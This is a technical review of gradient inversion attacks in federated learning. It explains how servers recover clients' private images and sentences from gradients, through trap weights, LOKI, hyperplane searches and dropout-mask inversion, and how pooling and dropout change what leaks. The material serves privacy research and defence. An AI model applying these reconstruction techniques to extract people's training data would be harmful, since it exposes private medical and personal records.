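The bias gradients have no separate maps, so the protocol mixes them. Without a separate bias gradient for each image, LOKI recovers the image's pattern but not its scale, so it rescales the image to make its brightest value 1. An image whose true maximum is below 1 therefore comes out too bright, as happened to one with a maximum of 0.78, but its content is unchanged.

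In the test with 100 clients and five local epochs described earlier, LOKI leaked about 83% of the CIFAR-100 images, 81.28% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 76.67% of the MNIST images. The best earlier combination of methods leaked less than 1%, because it could reach only one client per round. If 64 independent images were spread over 256 equally likely bins, each image would be alone in its bin 78% of the time, so LOKI does about as well as the number of bins allows.

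In these tests, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the server knew how brightness was distributed. They also tested a case where each client had medical images of a single class and the server started with a guess at the distribution. The server could then improve the thresholds by observing which neurons isolated an image. After one round of adjustment, the number of leaked images rose by 62% for clients that trained on batches of eight.

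In LOKI, the server inserts a convolutional layer and two dense layers in front of a ResNet-50, so the images don't pass through the ResNet's own convolutional layers before they leak. For 100 clients with 32 × 32 colour images, the inserted layers have about 79 million parameters, three times as many as the ResNet-50, although nearly all of the inserted parameters are zero. The same design would need almost four billion parameters for 224 × 224 images, so its success on small images doesn't show that it would be practical on full-size photographs.

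### Searching over many rounds

The attacks with trap weights and calculated biases have a geometric limit. The inputs that bring a neuron to zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, and the neuron responds only to inputs on one side. The neuron can isolate an image only if some hyperplane separates that image from the rest of the batch. If the inputs were single numbers, only the largest and the smallest could be isolated. Diana and colleagues prove that for random data with a fixed number of features, the share of examples that any such attack can isolate approaches zero as the batch grows.

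They use this result to explain why earlier attacks did worse on larger batches. This explanation is convincing for tables with a few columns but less so for photographs. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can normally separate any one of 100 points from the rest, just as a straight line can cut off any corner of a triangle. A server could therefore, in principle, isolate every image in a batch of 100. Trap weights miss half of the images because their hyperplanes are random.

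The hyperplane attack of Diana and colleagues avoids the limit by isolating an image between two parallel hyperplanes, as the imprint module does, but the server doesn't need to know how the data are distributed. It keeps a neuron's weights fixed and sends the client a different bias in each round, which moves the hyperplane through the data. It compares the gradients to search for a sequence of biases in which each step adds exactly one example. It also sets the later weights to control how much each example contributes to the gradient, and can then recover the examples one after another. The server can run this search on many neurons in parallel.

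Diana and colleagues report that their attack perfectly recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples, while the attack they compared it with failed at 64. Their attack requires the client to compute its gradient on the same complete dataset in every round, because a new random batch each time would change the points while the server was still searching for them. The server must also be able to select the same client often, which is easier with a few hospitals than with millions of phones.

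They describe the attack for a network with two dense layers, the first of which receives the data directly, and refer to earlier papers for other architectures. In a convolutional network, the server could place identity filters in front of the dense layers. These filters should remain accurate, since the client sends one gradient per round and the server can send fresh filters each time. But the attack would then also have to meet every condition that identity filters require, including enough output values in each layer.

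### Passive separation

A passive server can't choose weights or biases, so it has to separate whatever mixtures the client's gradient contains. Kariyappa and colleagues use independent component analysis to separate embeddings, and Bouros and Liavas (2026) restrict the search to the flat space that the ratios define. Neither approach requires a neuron with a single activation. Both constrain the input of a dense layer, which is an embedding if ordinary convolutional layers come first.

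Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report nearly complete recovery of ImageNet batches with a passive attack inspired by LT codes. These erasure codes protect a message against lost data packets. Each packet combines one or more blocks of the message. The receiver looks for a packet with only one block, removes that block from every other packet that contains it, and continues with any packets that now have a single block left. In a gradient, a neuron activated by only one image corresponds to a packet with one block. Starting from a few such neurons, the attack could therefore recover most of the batch, whereas the attacks with random weights need a separate neuron for every image.

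Removing a known image from another neuron's gradient is harder than removing a known block from a packet, because the server doesn't know the image's δ at that neuron. In the earlier example, suppose that only A and B activate a neuron, with δ values of −0.4 and 0.2. The neuron's weight gradient is (0.06, −0.10) and its bias gradient is −0.2. If the server knows A and correctly guesses that its δ is −0.4, it recovers B as (0.7, 0.3). If it guesses −0.5 instead, it gets about (0.53, 0.33), which is also a possible image. The server needs more information to choose between them, such as the gradient of a second neuron that the same two images activate.

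The recovery rate alone does not show that the attack works as well behind convolutional layers. Separating the inputs of a dense layer recovers the images only if that layer receives the pixels directly. Behind convolutional layers, the separated inputs are embeddings that the server still has to invert, and Kariyappa and colleagues' attack lost most of its accuracy at that step.

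## What pooling removes from the data and from the gradient

An attack that starts at a dense layer recovers that layer's input, which in many convolutional networks has already passed through a pooling layer. Boenisch and colleagues list pooling among the defences against their attack and say that networks with aggressive compression leak less. Wang and colleagues point out that most gradient-matching attacks delete some or all of a network's pooling layers to get better reconstructions.

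Pooling also changes the gradient by determining, in the backward pass, how much each output of the preceding convolutional layer contributes to that layer's gradients. Max pooling over 2 × 2 windows removes at least three quarters of these contributions. The server then has fewer values to start from and less information for recovering the missing ones. How much this protects the client depends on the kind of pooling and on the filters before it.

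### Smaller images at the dense layer

Suppose an active server uses identity filters followed by a 2 × 2 pooling layer. Pooling reduces a CIFAR-10 image from three 32 × 32 maps (3,072 values) to three 16 × 16 maps (768 values). The ratio formula recovers these 768 values exactly, so the server gets a 16 × 16 picture.

With average pooling, this picture is an ordinary thumbnail. Max pooling makes it brighter and can change its colours, because it takes the highest value in each colour channel separately. If a window contains one pure red, one pure green, one pure blue and one black pixel, max pooling produces a white pixel, while average pooling produces a dark grey one.

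Trap weights can still separate a batch after pooling. If only one pooled image activates a neuron, the server recovers that pooled image exactly. The server may have to retune the scaling factor s, since Boenisch and colleagues found that the best value is closer to 1 for larger inputs. Extraction-recall would be misleading here because it counts only exact copies of the original, so it could be zero even if the server had a clear thumbnail of every image in the batch.

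Boenisch and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with two standard architectures, VGG7 and ResNet20. In VGG7, they set all the convolutional layers to identity maps. In ResNet20, they used the skip connections to carry the image and set the last pooling layer to average pooling. They extracted individual images from both networks, but the images were smaller than the originals, which they attribute to the pooling layers.

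The size of the pooling window matters greatly in such a test. Many ResNets end by averaging each whole map into a single number. If only three maps carried the image, this averaging would reduce the image to its average colour.

#### A small network with max pooling and dropout

Boenisch and colleagues also tested a smaller network that other researchers had proposed for federated learning. It has a convolutional layer with 32 filters, a max pooling layer, a second convolutional layer with 64 filters, a dropout layer and then the dense layer they attacked. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with batches of 1 and 20 images. They removed the pooling layer to see the effect of dropout alone.

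They report the results as pictures, without a score for how closely the reconstructions match the originals. The lossy layers made the reconstructions worse, but individual images were often still recognisable. The condition they call pooling without dropout used a dropout rate of 0.1, so about a tenth of the values were also missing from those pictures. The test therefore slightly overstates the damage pooling does on its own.

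They suggest that an attacker could improve such images afterwards, for instance by decompressing them. Software that enlarges a thumbnail can make it easier to read, but any detail it adds is based on what photographs usually look like.

The small network's dense layer can also receive more than a thumbnail of the image. For a 32 × 32 colour image, it receives 64 maps of 16 × 16, or 16,384 values, over five times as many as the image contains. Identity filters use only three of the 32 maps that enter the pooling layer, so the server could use some of the others to carry information that pooling would otherwise remove.

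### Shifted copies of the image

The server can place several filters before the pooling layer, each shifting the image by a different amount, so that pooling groups the pixels differently in each copy. The following example is made up.

Suppose a row of four pixels, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), passes through two filters, and each filter's output is pooled in pairs. The first filter copies the row. The second shifts it right by one pixel, adding a zero from the padding at the front and dropping the last pixel, which gives (0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The table compares the original row with one whose two middle pixels are swapped.

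| Row of pixels | Average of each pair | Average after the shift | Maximum of each pair | Maximum after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.2 |

Average pooling determines all four pixels. The first shifted pair contains the first pixel and a zero, so that pixel is twice 0.45, or 0.9. The first unshifted pair adds up to 1.1, so the second pixel is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. In the same way, the third pixel is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the fourth is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

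With max pooling, both rows give the same four outputs. The server can infer that the first pixel is 0.9, the last is 0.4 and one of the middle pixels is 0.2. It can't determine which one, or anything about the other except that it is no larger than 0.2.

This recovery from averages is sensitive to errors because the server calculates each pixel from the one before it. If noise changes 0.45 to 0.46, the server gets (0.92, 0.18, 0.12, 0.38), so one wrong reading affects the whole row. The recovery also depends on the zero at the edge. Without it, the row (1.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) would fit the remaining averages just as well.

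#### How many filters this takes

In two dimensions, the server needs the same four copies of each colour that Wang and colleagues use, or 12 maps for a colour image. If the small network used average pooling, 12 of its 32 filters would be enough to carry the whole image past the pooling layer.

Each further pooling layer multiplies the number of maps the server needs by four, the same increase as for size-reducing filters. In a VGG-16 with average pooling, the server would need 12, 48 and 192 maps before the first three pooling layers, where the network has 64, 128 and 256. It would need 768 before the fourth, where the network has only 512. Average pooling therefore protects the image from this server only once the network has too few maps to preserve it.

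Max pooling requires more maps and can lose information even with enough of them. In the example above, Wang and colleagues' reversed copies would separate the two rows because they give the smallest value in each window. These minimums are 0.2 and 0.1 for the first row and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. The maximum and minimum of a pair add up to its sum, so the server can get from them everything that average pooling would reveal.

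The maximum and minimum of a 2 × 2 window account for only two of its four values. Shifted copies put each pixel in four windows, which narrow the range of values it could have, as described earlier.

Where brightness changes evenly, the range shrinks to a single value because the pixel is the largest value in the window on its darker side and the smallest in the window on the opposite side. In fine texture, a pixel can lie between the extremes in all four windows, so the server has to guess its value. A single max pooling layer therefore removes texture more than it removes smooth shading.

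The network's width accounts for only part of the loss. Wang and colleagues calculate that VGG-16's features could in principle hold a colour image of 91 × 91 pixels, but their construction reaches at most 56 × 56 because a convolutional network can't combine pixels arbitrarily. Max pooling also requires reversed copies, which take up half of the maps the construction uses.

### What pooling does to δ

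So far the server has used only the dense layer's gradients. The gradients of the convolutional layers depend on δ, which pooling changes.

Max pooling keeps only the largest output in each window, so it passes the derivative back to that output and gives the others zero. Average pooling divides the derivative equally, so each output in a 2 × 2 window gets a quarter. The derivative at each output is then multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which for ReLU is zero if the value was negative before activation.

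The earlier convolution with the kernel (1, 2) shows the difference. Its input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9), now padded with a zero at the end, so its outputs are 1.6, 1.7, 2.3 and 0.9. Suppose the network pools these outputs in pairs and the derivatives with respect to the two pooled values are −0.4 and −0.2.

| | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled outputs | 1.7, 2.3 | 1.65, 1.60 |
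| δ | 0, −0.4, −0.2, 0 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Gradient of the first weight | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Gradient of the second weight | −0.38 | −0.33 |

With max pooling, the first input value does not affect the gradient, because the kernel covers it only at the first position, where δ is zero. With average pooling, every input value contributes, but the gradient of the first weight depends only on the sum of the first two values and the sum of the last two.

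Larger kernels make it harder for a pixel to disappear from the gradient in this way. In a padded layer with 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of one, each pixel lies under the kernel at all four positions of at least one 2 × 2 pooling window, so the patch that produces the maximum includes the pixel whichever position it comes from. Max pooling still removes many patches from the gradient, but every pixel contributes unless the windows that would include it have zero derivatives.

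Very large max pooling windows can increase the leak from the gradient, even though they compress the forward pass strongly. If a single window covers a whole feature map, only one position has a non-zero δ, and the ratio formula recovers the patch at that position exactly, as in the exception described at the start. If the first layer has six 3 × 3 filters, a passive server can recover six exact patches of a single image, although not their locations.

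### Solving the equations of a pooled layer

A passive server that works backwards from the dense layer obtains the pooled outputs and the derivatives with respect to them. Without pooling, it could use these to write the weight and gradient constraints for the convolutional layer with known coefficients.

Max pooling keeps the weight constraints linear, since an increasing activation function doesn't change which output in a window is the largest. The server can undo the activation function to get the largest value of z in each window, which is also an upper bound on the other values. But it can't recover the position of the maximum, so it can't determine which equation to write or where δ is non-zero.

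In the example above, a server that knew these positions could calculate the last three input values exactly and narrow the first to between 0 and 0.3. Without the positions, it can't rule out the input (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9). That input would give convolution outputs of 1.7, 1.5, 2.3 and 0.9, with the maxima in the first and third positions. It would produce the same pooled outputs and gradients as the true input.

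There are too many combinations of maximum positions to try them all. The maximum can be in any of four positions in a 2 × 2 window, and a padded filter on a 32 × 32 image has 256 windows, so a single filter allows 4²⁵⁶ combinations. Gradient matching avoids this search because any candidate image determines where the maxima are. But a small change to the candidate can move a maximum and change the gradient abruptly, which makes the optimization less stable.

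Average pooling leaves no uncertainty about the positions. In the same example, the server has two weight constraints and two gradient constraints, but one of the four is redundant. Both the true input and (0.05, 0.95, 0.2, 1.0) satisfy all four. A second filter whose weights were not proportional to the first filter's would let the server determine the input, because the pooled outputs of the two filters would give four independent equations for the four input values.

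This calculation assumes that all the outputs are positive, so that ReLU leaves them unchanged. If some are negative, ReLU replaces them with zeros before pooling, and the server knows only the resulting average. An active server can avoid this problem by choosing filters that keep every output positive. With sigmoid or tanh, the server can't undo the activation function because it knows only the average of four activated values. The equation is then no longer linear, and the server doesn't know the four slopes it needs to calculate δ.

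This limits what follows from Chen and Campbell's remark that average pooling can count as convolution. The remark is true of the pooling layer itself, but that layer has no trainable weights, so it provides no gradient constraints. Each equation it does provide contains four unknowns. A server that solved one layer at a time would have to stop there unless it treated the pooling layer and the preceding convolution as one layer.

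#### The effect on the number of equations

Chen and Campbell's smallest network has one convolutional layer with six 3 × 3 filters, a stride of one and no padding. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the layer's 5,400 outputs give more than enough equations to solve for them. R-GAP recovered the test images almost exactly.

If 2 × 2 average pooling came directly after the filters, before the activation function, the two layers together would act like a single layer with 4 × 4 filters and a stride of two. The server would have 1,350 weight constraints and 162 gradient constraints, of which 36 would be redundant. That would leave it at least 1,596 equations short of determining the input. Zhu and Blaschko's rank analysis index, which counts redundant equations as if they were independent, would rise from −2,490 to 1,560.

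Max pooling would also leave one equation per window, or 1,350 in all, if the server knew where the maxima were. Both kinds of pooling would therefore prevent a passive server from recovering the image exactly in this network. With more filters, average pooling would lose much of this protection, while max pooling would still hide the positions of the maxima.

### Pooling compared with strides

An active server that also chooses the architecture can leave pooling out. Boenisch and colleagues propose replacing it with the size-reducing filters described earlier, which lose no information if the later layers have enough feature maps. Using shifted copies with average pooling also depends on having enough feature maps in those layers.

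Wang and colleagues measured how replacing pooling with strides of two in the convolutional layers affects several attacks. For LeNet5, which has average pooling, they used ten random batches of 100 MNIST digits. They tested DLG, iDLG (a version of DLG that works out the label first), Geiping and colleagues' version of gradient matching, their own MKOR, and class fishing. In class fishing, an active server sets most of the last layer's weights to zero so that one class dominates the gradient. Class fishing recovers one image per batch, so it has no average score. The table gives SSIM scores.

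| Attack | Best image, pooling | Best image, strides | Average, pooling | Average, strides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| iDLG | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Class fishing | 0.21 | 0.42 | – | – |
| MKOR | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Replacing average pooling with strides clearly helped the three stronger attacks. DLG and iDLG failed with either network, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

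On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, which uses max pooling, the same change improved MKOR's scores, given earlier, but made no difference to class fishing or to the attack by Geiping and colleagues. Something other than pooling probably limited those two attacks on batches of 100.

Wang and colleagues also added noise to the gradients in their ImageNet tests, with a normalised standard deviation of 0.1. For batches with one image per class, MKOR's average fell from 0.48 to 0.45 with pooling and from 1.00 to 0.80 with strides. For random batches, it fell from 0.42 to 0.41 with pooling and from 0.72 to 0.52 with strides. The noise narrowed the gap between the two networks, but the one with strides still leaked more.

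These tests compare strides to average pooling on one network and to max pooling on another. They don't compare the two kinds of pooling on the same network, so the view that max pooling hides more from an active server rests on the arithmetic above. As explained earlier, the ImageNet comparison also changed more than the pooling.

A stride greater than one can also lose information if the layer has few filters. R-GAP's mean squared error was 0.0346 on Chen and Campbell's network with six 4 × 4 filters and a stride of two, which was 1,470 equations short. The error was almost zero on their six-filter network with a stride of one. In their networks with two convolutional layers, R-GAP was almost exact when the second layer had nine 3 × 3 filters and a stride of one, but the error was 0.0531 when that layer had three 4 × 4 filters and a stride of two. The kernel size changed in both comparisons,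 and the number of filters also changed in the second, so the stride is not the only possible cause. Still, a client can't assume that a network without pooling layers passes on the whole image.

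## How dropout changes recovery, before and after the dense layer

Dropout before the first dense layer removes some of the values that the ratio formula would recover. Dropout after that layer switches off some neurons, but the server can still recover the whole input from the others.

### Dropout before the dense layer

Most training programs divide the values that survive dropout by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, so that the next layer receives the same total on average. Suppose the features (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) enter a dropout layer with p = 0.5 and mask (1, 0, 1, 1). The dense layer then receives (0.4, 0, 1.0, 1.8). A neuron with δ = −0.4 has the weight gradient (−0.16, 0, −0.40, −0.72), and dividing this by the bias gradient, −0.4, gives the dense layer's input. The server knows p because it is part of the architecture, so it halves the result and gets (0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.9).

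The missing value can't be recovered from the other neurons' gradients because those neurons all received the same zero, so that column of the weight gradient is zero in every row.

The server often can't tell which zeros came from dropout. If the features passed through a ReLU first, some may already have been zero. When half of the features are zero before dropout, p = 0.5 leaves three quarters of all features at zero, and a third of those zeros were positive before dropout. A server that searches for a matching image can avoid the problem by comparing only the positive features, but this leaves fewer features to compare.

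#### Filling the gaps

With identity filters, the features are pixel values, so the server gets a picture with random holes. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so small holes are easy to fill. A missing value away from the edge has at least one surviving neighbour in the same colour channel on its four sides 94% of the time at p = 0.5, and 34% of the time at p = 0.9. This is consistent with the results of Boenisch and colleagues, who tested a small network and found that individual images were often still recognisable despite dropout.

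An active server can also send several copies of the picture through the dropout layer. That network has 64 filters before that layer, enough for 21 copies of each colour, and dropout zeroes values in each copy independently. At p = 0.5, the chance that a value is missing from all 21 copies is about one in two million. Even at p = 0.9, about 89% of the values survive in at least one copy.

A client that trains on the same image in several rounds gives the server a similar advantage, because dropout draws a new mask each time. If the server sends fresh identity filters in every round, about one value in a thousand is still missing after ten gradients at p = 0.5.

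However, the server needs the ten gradients separately. If the client takes several steps before it reports back, the update adds up gradients with different masks. Suppose the client takes two steps on one image at p = 0.5, and a neuron has δ = −0.4 in the first step and −0.2 in the second. Each pixel then appears in the ratio at 0, 2/3, 4/3 or 2 times its true value, depending on which steps kept it. The server therefore gets a speckled copy of the image, whereas a dense layer at the front of the network would still reveal the image exactly after both steps if there were no dropout before it.

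#### The convolutional gradients after dropout

A passive server may be able to fill the gaps by solving for the input of the last convolutional layer. The gradient constraints require that layer's δ, which the server can still calculate for a single image despite dropout. A dropped feature cannot affect the loss, so its δ is zero, as it is for a feature that ReLU has set to zero. The server therefore doesn't need to know which of the two happened. For a positive feature, it calculates δ by dividing the derivative of the loss with respect to the dense layer's input by 1 − p.

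Dropout removes the weight constraint for each dropped value. In the earlier example with the kernel (1, 2), the convolution had three outputs, and the server had four independent equations for four unknown inputs. If dropout removes the second output, only three of these equations remain. A second filter could supply the missing equation. Once the server has solved for the layer's input, it can run the layer forwards to compute the features that dropout removed.

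This is only a calculation, and it applies only if the dropout layer directly follows the convolutional layer and its ReLU. If a max pooling layer comes between them, the server again lacks the positions of the maxima.

### Dropout after the dense layer

When dropout follows the dense layer, it sets the outputs of some neurons to zero. A dropped neuron has no effect on the loss, so its weight and bias gradients are both zero, as they are for a neuron that ReLU has switched off. For a neuron that dropout keeps, both gradients are multiplied by 1/(1 − p), which cancels when the weight gradient is divided by the bias gradient.

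With a single example, the server therefore loses only some of its redundant copies, and one remaining copy is enough for recovery. If 64 neurons would otherwise be active, dropout at p = 0.5 drops all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴.

#### How dropout can separate a batch

Dropout after the dense layer can help the attacker when the gradient comes from a batch. Dropout normally draws a separate mask for each example, so in a batch of twenty images it may remove a neuron's response to all but one. The ratio formula then returns the dense layer's input for that image alone.

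The earlier formula for single activations gives the size of this effect. Suppose a batch has B = 20 images and each activates a neuron with probability q = 0.5. An image contributes to the neuron's gradient only if it activates the neuron and dropout keeps the neuron's output, so the probability becomes q(1 − p). Without dropout, the expected number of neurons that isolate an image, out of 1,000, is

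1,000 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5¹⁹ ≈ 0.02.

At p = 0.5 it is

1,000 × 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 21.

| Dropout rate | Chance that an image contributes to a neuron's gradient | Expected neurons with exactly one image, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 137 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 377 |

Some of the 21 neurons at p = 0.5 would isolate the same image, so the server would recover about 13 of the 20 images on average.

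This calculation assumes that the images activate each neuron independently and that all neurons have the same q. In a real network, q varies between neurons, and some neurons isolate images without any dropout, so the improvement can be much smaller than a factor of a thousand. The calculation also assumes an independent dropout mask for each image. If the client used one mask for the whole batch, dropout would silence a neuron for all the images and could not separate them.

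Dropout helps the attack only when too many images activate each neuron. Trap weights and calculated biases are already designed so that each image activates a neuron with probability q = 1/B, so dropout makes these attacks slightly worse. With B = 100 and q = 0.01, dropout at p = 0.5 lowers the chance that a neuron isolates an image from 37% to 30%. An active server that knows p can correct for this by aiming for q = 0.02, which dropout then halves to 0.01.

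Dropout disrupts the imprint module more, because the module's subtraction works only if an image has the same δ at both neurons. In the earlier example, images B and C activated the neuron with threshold 0.4, and only C activated the neuron with threshold 0.6. If dropout removes C from the first neuron but not from the second, subtracting and dividing gives (0.67, 0.47) instead of B's pixels, (0.7, 0.3). But a server that inserts this module also chooses the layers around it, so it can omit dropout.

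### The Fidel experiments

In *Fidel*, Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021) found that dropout after the first dense layer helped a passive server recover inputs. Their First Dense Layer Attack applies the ratio formula to each neuron in that layer. They tested it on a dense network with 128 neurons in its first layer and on a small convolutional network.

For the dense network, they used MNIST digits and varied the number of images on the client. They counted an image as fully revealed if its correlation with any reconstruction was at least 0.98. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so this is a looser standard than the exact recovery that extraction-recall requires. They counted each image once, however many neurons revealed it, and averaged the results over 200 measurements.

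Both ReLU and dropout increased the number of images the attack recovered. In the worst case for the client, the server recovered 20 of 30 images. Even with 200 images on the client, the attack still recovered more than one image on average in nearly all the settings tested.

These numbers are much higher than the calculation with q = 0.5 predicts. With 128 neurons, 30 images and p = 0.5, an average of only about 0.2 neurons would isolate an image. If each image instead contributed to each neuron with the ideal probability of 1/30, the server would recover about 24 of the 30. The trained neurons must therefore have been far more selective than q = 0.5 implies.

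The looser standard accounts for some of the difference. Enthoven and Al-Ars explain that a neuron can reveal an image even when other images also activate it, as long as their gradients are at least ten times smaller. In one of their examples, a 4 and a 5 are faintly visible in a reconstruction but don't obscure the 9. They don't state the dropout rate, so the size of the effect they found can't be compared directly with the table above.

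The convolutional network had 32 filters of size 3 × 3, a 2 × 2 max pooling layer and then a dense layer with 128 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the server first recovered the pooled feature maps and then used a trained decoder to turn them into images. It recovered more than 13 of 20 images with a correlation of at least 0.98.

That is a surprisingly good result for an attack on a network with max pooling. One reason is probably that the 32 pooled maps hold 7,200 values, more than twice the 3,072 in the image. The decoder also had favourable training data, since Enthoven and Al-Ars trained it on 6,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and took the client's images from the remaining 4,000. They still recovered fewer images than from the dense network, and they suggest the decoder and the pooling layer as possible causes.

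Dropout came after the dense layer in these experiments, so it left no gaps in the feature maps. The results therefore don't conflict with those of Boenisch and colleagues, who placed dropout before the dense layer and recovered worse images.

### Why an unknown mask disrupts gradient matching

The best evidence that dropout protects clients comes from gradient matching, where the server has to compute trial gradients in its own copy of the network. If that copy uses a different dropout mask from the client's, even the correct image won't reproduce the client's gradient.

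In the first example, the client's mask was (1, 0, 1, 1) and the neuron's weight gradient was (−0.16, 0, −0.40, −0.72). Suppose the server has found the correct features but uses the mask (1, 1, 0, 1). With the same δ, it computes (−0.16, −0.56, 0, −0.72). The second and third entries don't match the client's, and no change to the features can fix the third, because the server's mask keeps it at zero. The server could switch dropout off, but the second entry would then be nonzero unless the server wrongly set that feature to zero.

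Guessing the mask is hopeless for a layer of realistic size. At p = 0.5, a layer with only 100 values has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely masks. Drawing a new mask at every step of the search doesn't help either, because the gradient the server computes to match the client's then changes even when the image stays the same.

In experiments reported in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020) observed that with dropout in the network, the attack's gradient was different at every query and could not converge to the client's. They say that pooling, by contrast, cannot prevent the attack because pooling layers have no parameters. But dropout layers have no parameters either. The relevant difference is that a pooling layer always gives the same output for the same input, while a dropout layer does not.

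Zheng (2021) proposed dropout as a defence in *Dropout against Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Zheng placed a dropout layer between the convolutional layers and the classifier of LeNet-5 and attacked the network with iDLG on CIFAR-10 images. After 5,800 iterations, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.533 without dropout, 0.598 at p = 0.3, 0.584 at p = 0.4 and 0.612 at p = 0.5.

This is weak evidence that dropout protects the inputs. The error rose by only 15% and did not rise steadily with the dropout rate. The attack also did badly without dropout, so there was little left for dropout to protect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey picture can't have an RMSE above 0.5, so the attack's average of 0.533 is worse than guessing grey for every pixel.

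Zheng recommends a dropout rate of 0.3 to 0.5 but says dropout is not a final solution. Some of the original image remained recoverable at fairly high dropout rates, and dropout did not stop the attack from identifying the label. He considers cryptographic methods the safest choice for sensitive data.

#### Missing information or a missing mask

Dropout could defeat gradient matching either because it removes information from the gradient or because the server doesn't know the client's dropout mask. Scheliga, Maeder and Seeland distinguished between these explanations in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (2022) by giving one attacker the mask.

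One experiment used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. On CIFAR-10, ordinary gradient matching reached an SSIM of 0.87 without dropout, so the reconstructions were close to the originals. Dropout at p = 0.25 lowered the score to 0.01. An attacker who knew the dropout mask reached 0.93, slightly better than without dropout.

At this dropout rate, the gradient still contained enough information to recover the images. Nearly all of the apparent protection came from the server not knowing the mask. This protects the client much less than an actual loss of information would, because the server can try to find the mask too.

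### Searching for the image and the mask together

In the same paper, Scheliga and colleagues propose the Dropout Inversion Attack, which is gradient matching with the dropout masks as additional unknowns. The server starts with random masks and adjusts them together with the image. It doesn't draw new masks at each step, so the search has a stable target.

The server can't always separate the mask from the features using the dense layer's gradient alone. If it allows mask values between 0 and 1, a feature of 0.8 with a mask value of 0.5 gives the same product as a feature of 0.4 with a mask value of 1. The convolutional gradients help it choose between the two, because the recovered image also has to reproduce those gradients.

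The table gives the SSIM scores on MNIST at p = 0.75.

| Network | Ordinary gradient matching | Dropout Inversion Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | 0.09 | 0.93 |

Both networks applied dropout only before the output layer. It removed three quarters of the features entering that layer, but the convolutional layers before it processed the complete image, and the server received their gradients, which were computed through the remaining quarter. MNIST digits are also simple images. The scores therefore don't show that the attack would do as well with dropout between the convolutional layers or on detailed photographs.

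Scheliga and colleagues point out that the server can read the mask directly from the zeros in the gradient, without searching for it, if the batch contains one example and the layer has no ReLU. With ReLU, the zeros are ambiguous, as described above. A ResNet is a partial exception because it averages each map after the last ReLU. The average is zero only if every value in the map is zero, so most zeros in a single image's gradient probably come from dropout.

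The results for the vision transformer are less clear. For CIFAR-10 at p = 0.25, the paper reports an SSIM of 0.50 for the Dropout Inversion Attack in one table and 0.87 in another. Both are far above the 0.01 of ordinary gradient matching, but 0.50 would mean that the attack recovers only part of the image quality, while 0.87 would mean that dropout offers no protection.

#### Conditions for finding the mask

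The attack assumes that the server knows the dropout rate and the labels. The assumption about the dropout rate is reasonable, since the server distributes the architecture. The server can often infer the label of a single example from the gradient, as in Zheng's test, but this is harder for a batch with several examples of the same class.

Larger batches also add unknown masks. For 16 images and a 512-value dropout layer, the server has to find 16 × 512 = 8,192 mask values as well as the images, but the client still sends only one averaged gradient.

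Scheliga and colleagues consider clients that take one local training step. If a client takes five steps on the same 16 images, the number of mask values rises to 40,960. The weights also change between steps, so the server would have to simulate the client's training with a different set of masks at each step.

The attack also has the general weaknesses of gradient matching. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) considers optimisation-based attacks the most practical type but calls their performance unsatisfactory. A server that knows the dropout mask still has to solve the same problem it would face without dropout.

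### Tests on language models

Later work has accepted the finding about dropout without always retesting it. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites it as a reason to switch dropout off in its evaluation, which favours the attacker but provides no new evidence on whether the server can find the masks.

Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, did test it, on the text models BERT and RoBERTa. Their attack, GRAB, alternates between two searches. One adjusts the words (represented as lists of numbers), the dropout masks and, if necessary, the labels, keeping each mask value between 0 and 1. The other puts the recovered words in order.

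Searching for the masks improved GRAB's recovery of single sentences from CoLA, a collection of short English sentences. Recovery is measured by ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words match regardless of order. The score rose from 64.6 without the search to 84.8 with it for the large version of BERT, and from 7.1 to 74.1 for the large version of RoBERTa.

Feng and colleagues attribute the large gain on RoBERTa to its many dropout layers. This may explain why the larger RoBERTa is harder to attack than the smaller ones. But the large BERT also has 24 layers and lost far less without the mask search, so some other difference between the two models must matter too.

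The GRAB experiments also relax some of the conditions in the image experiments. On the standard-size BERT, GRAB did about as well without the labels and exact sentence lengths as with them. It still needed the length of the longest sentence. Without the labels and exact lengths, it scored 80.7 on batches of two sentences and 53.8 on batches of 32. Recovery gets worse as the batch grows, but a batch of 32 does not prevent it, even though each sentence has its own dropout masks. The client took only one training step in these tests, so they don't show whether a server could find masks that change over several local steps.

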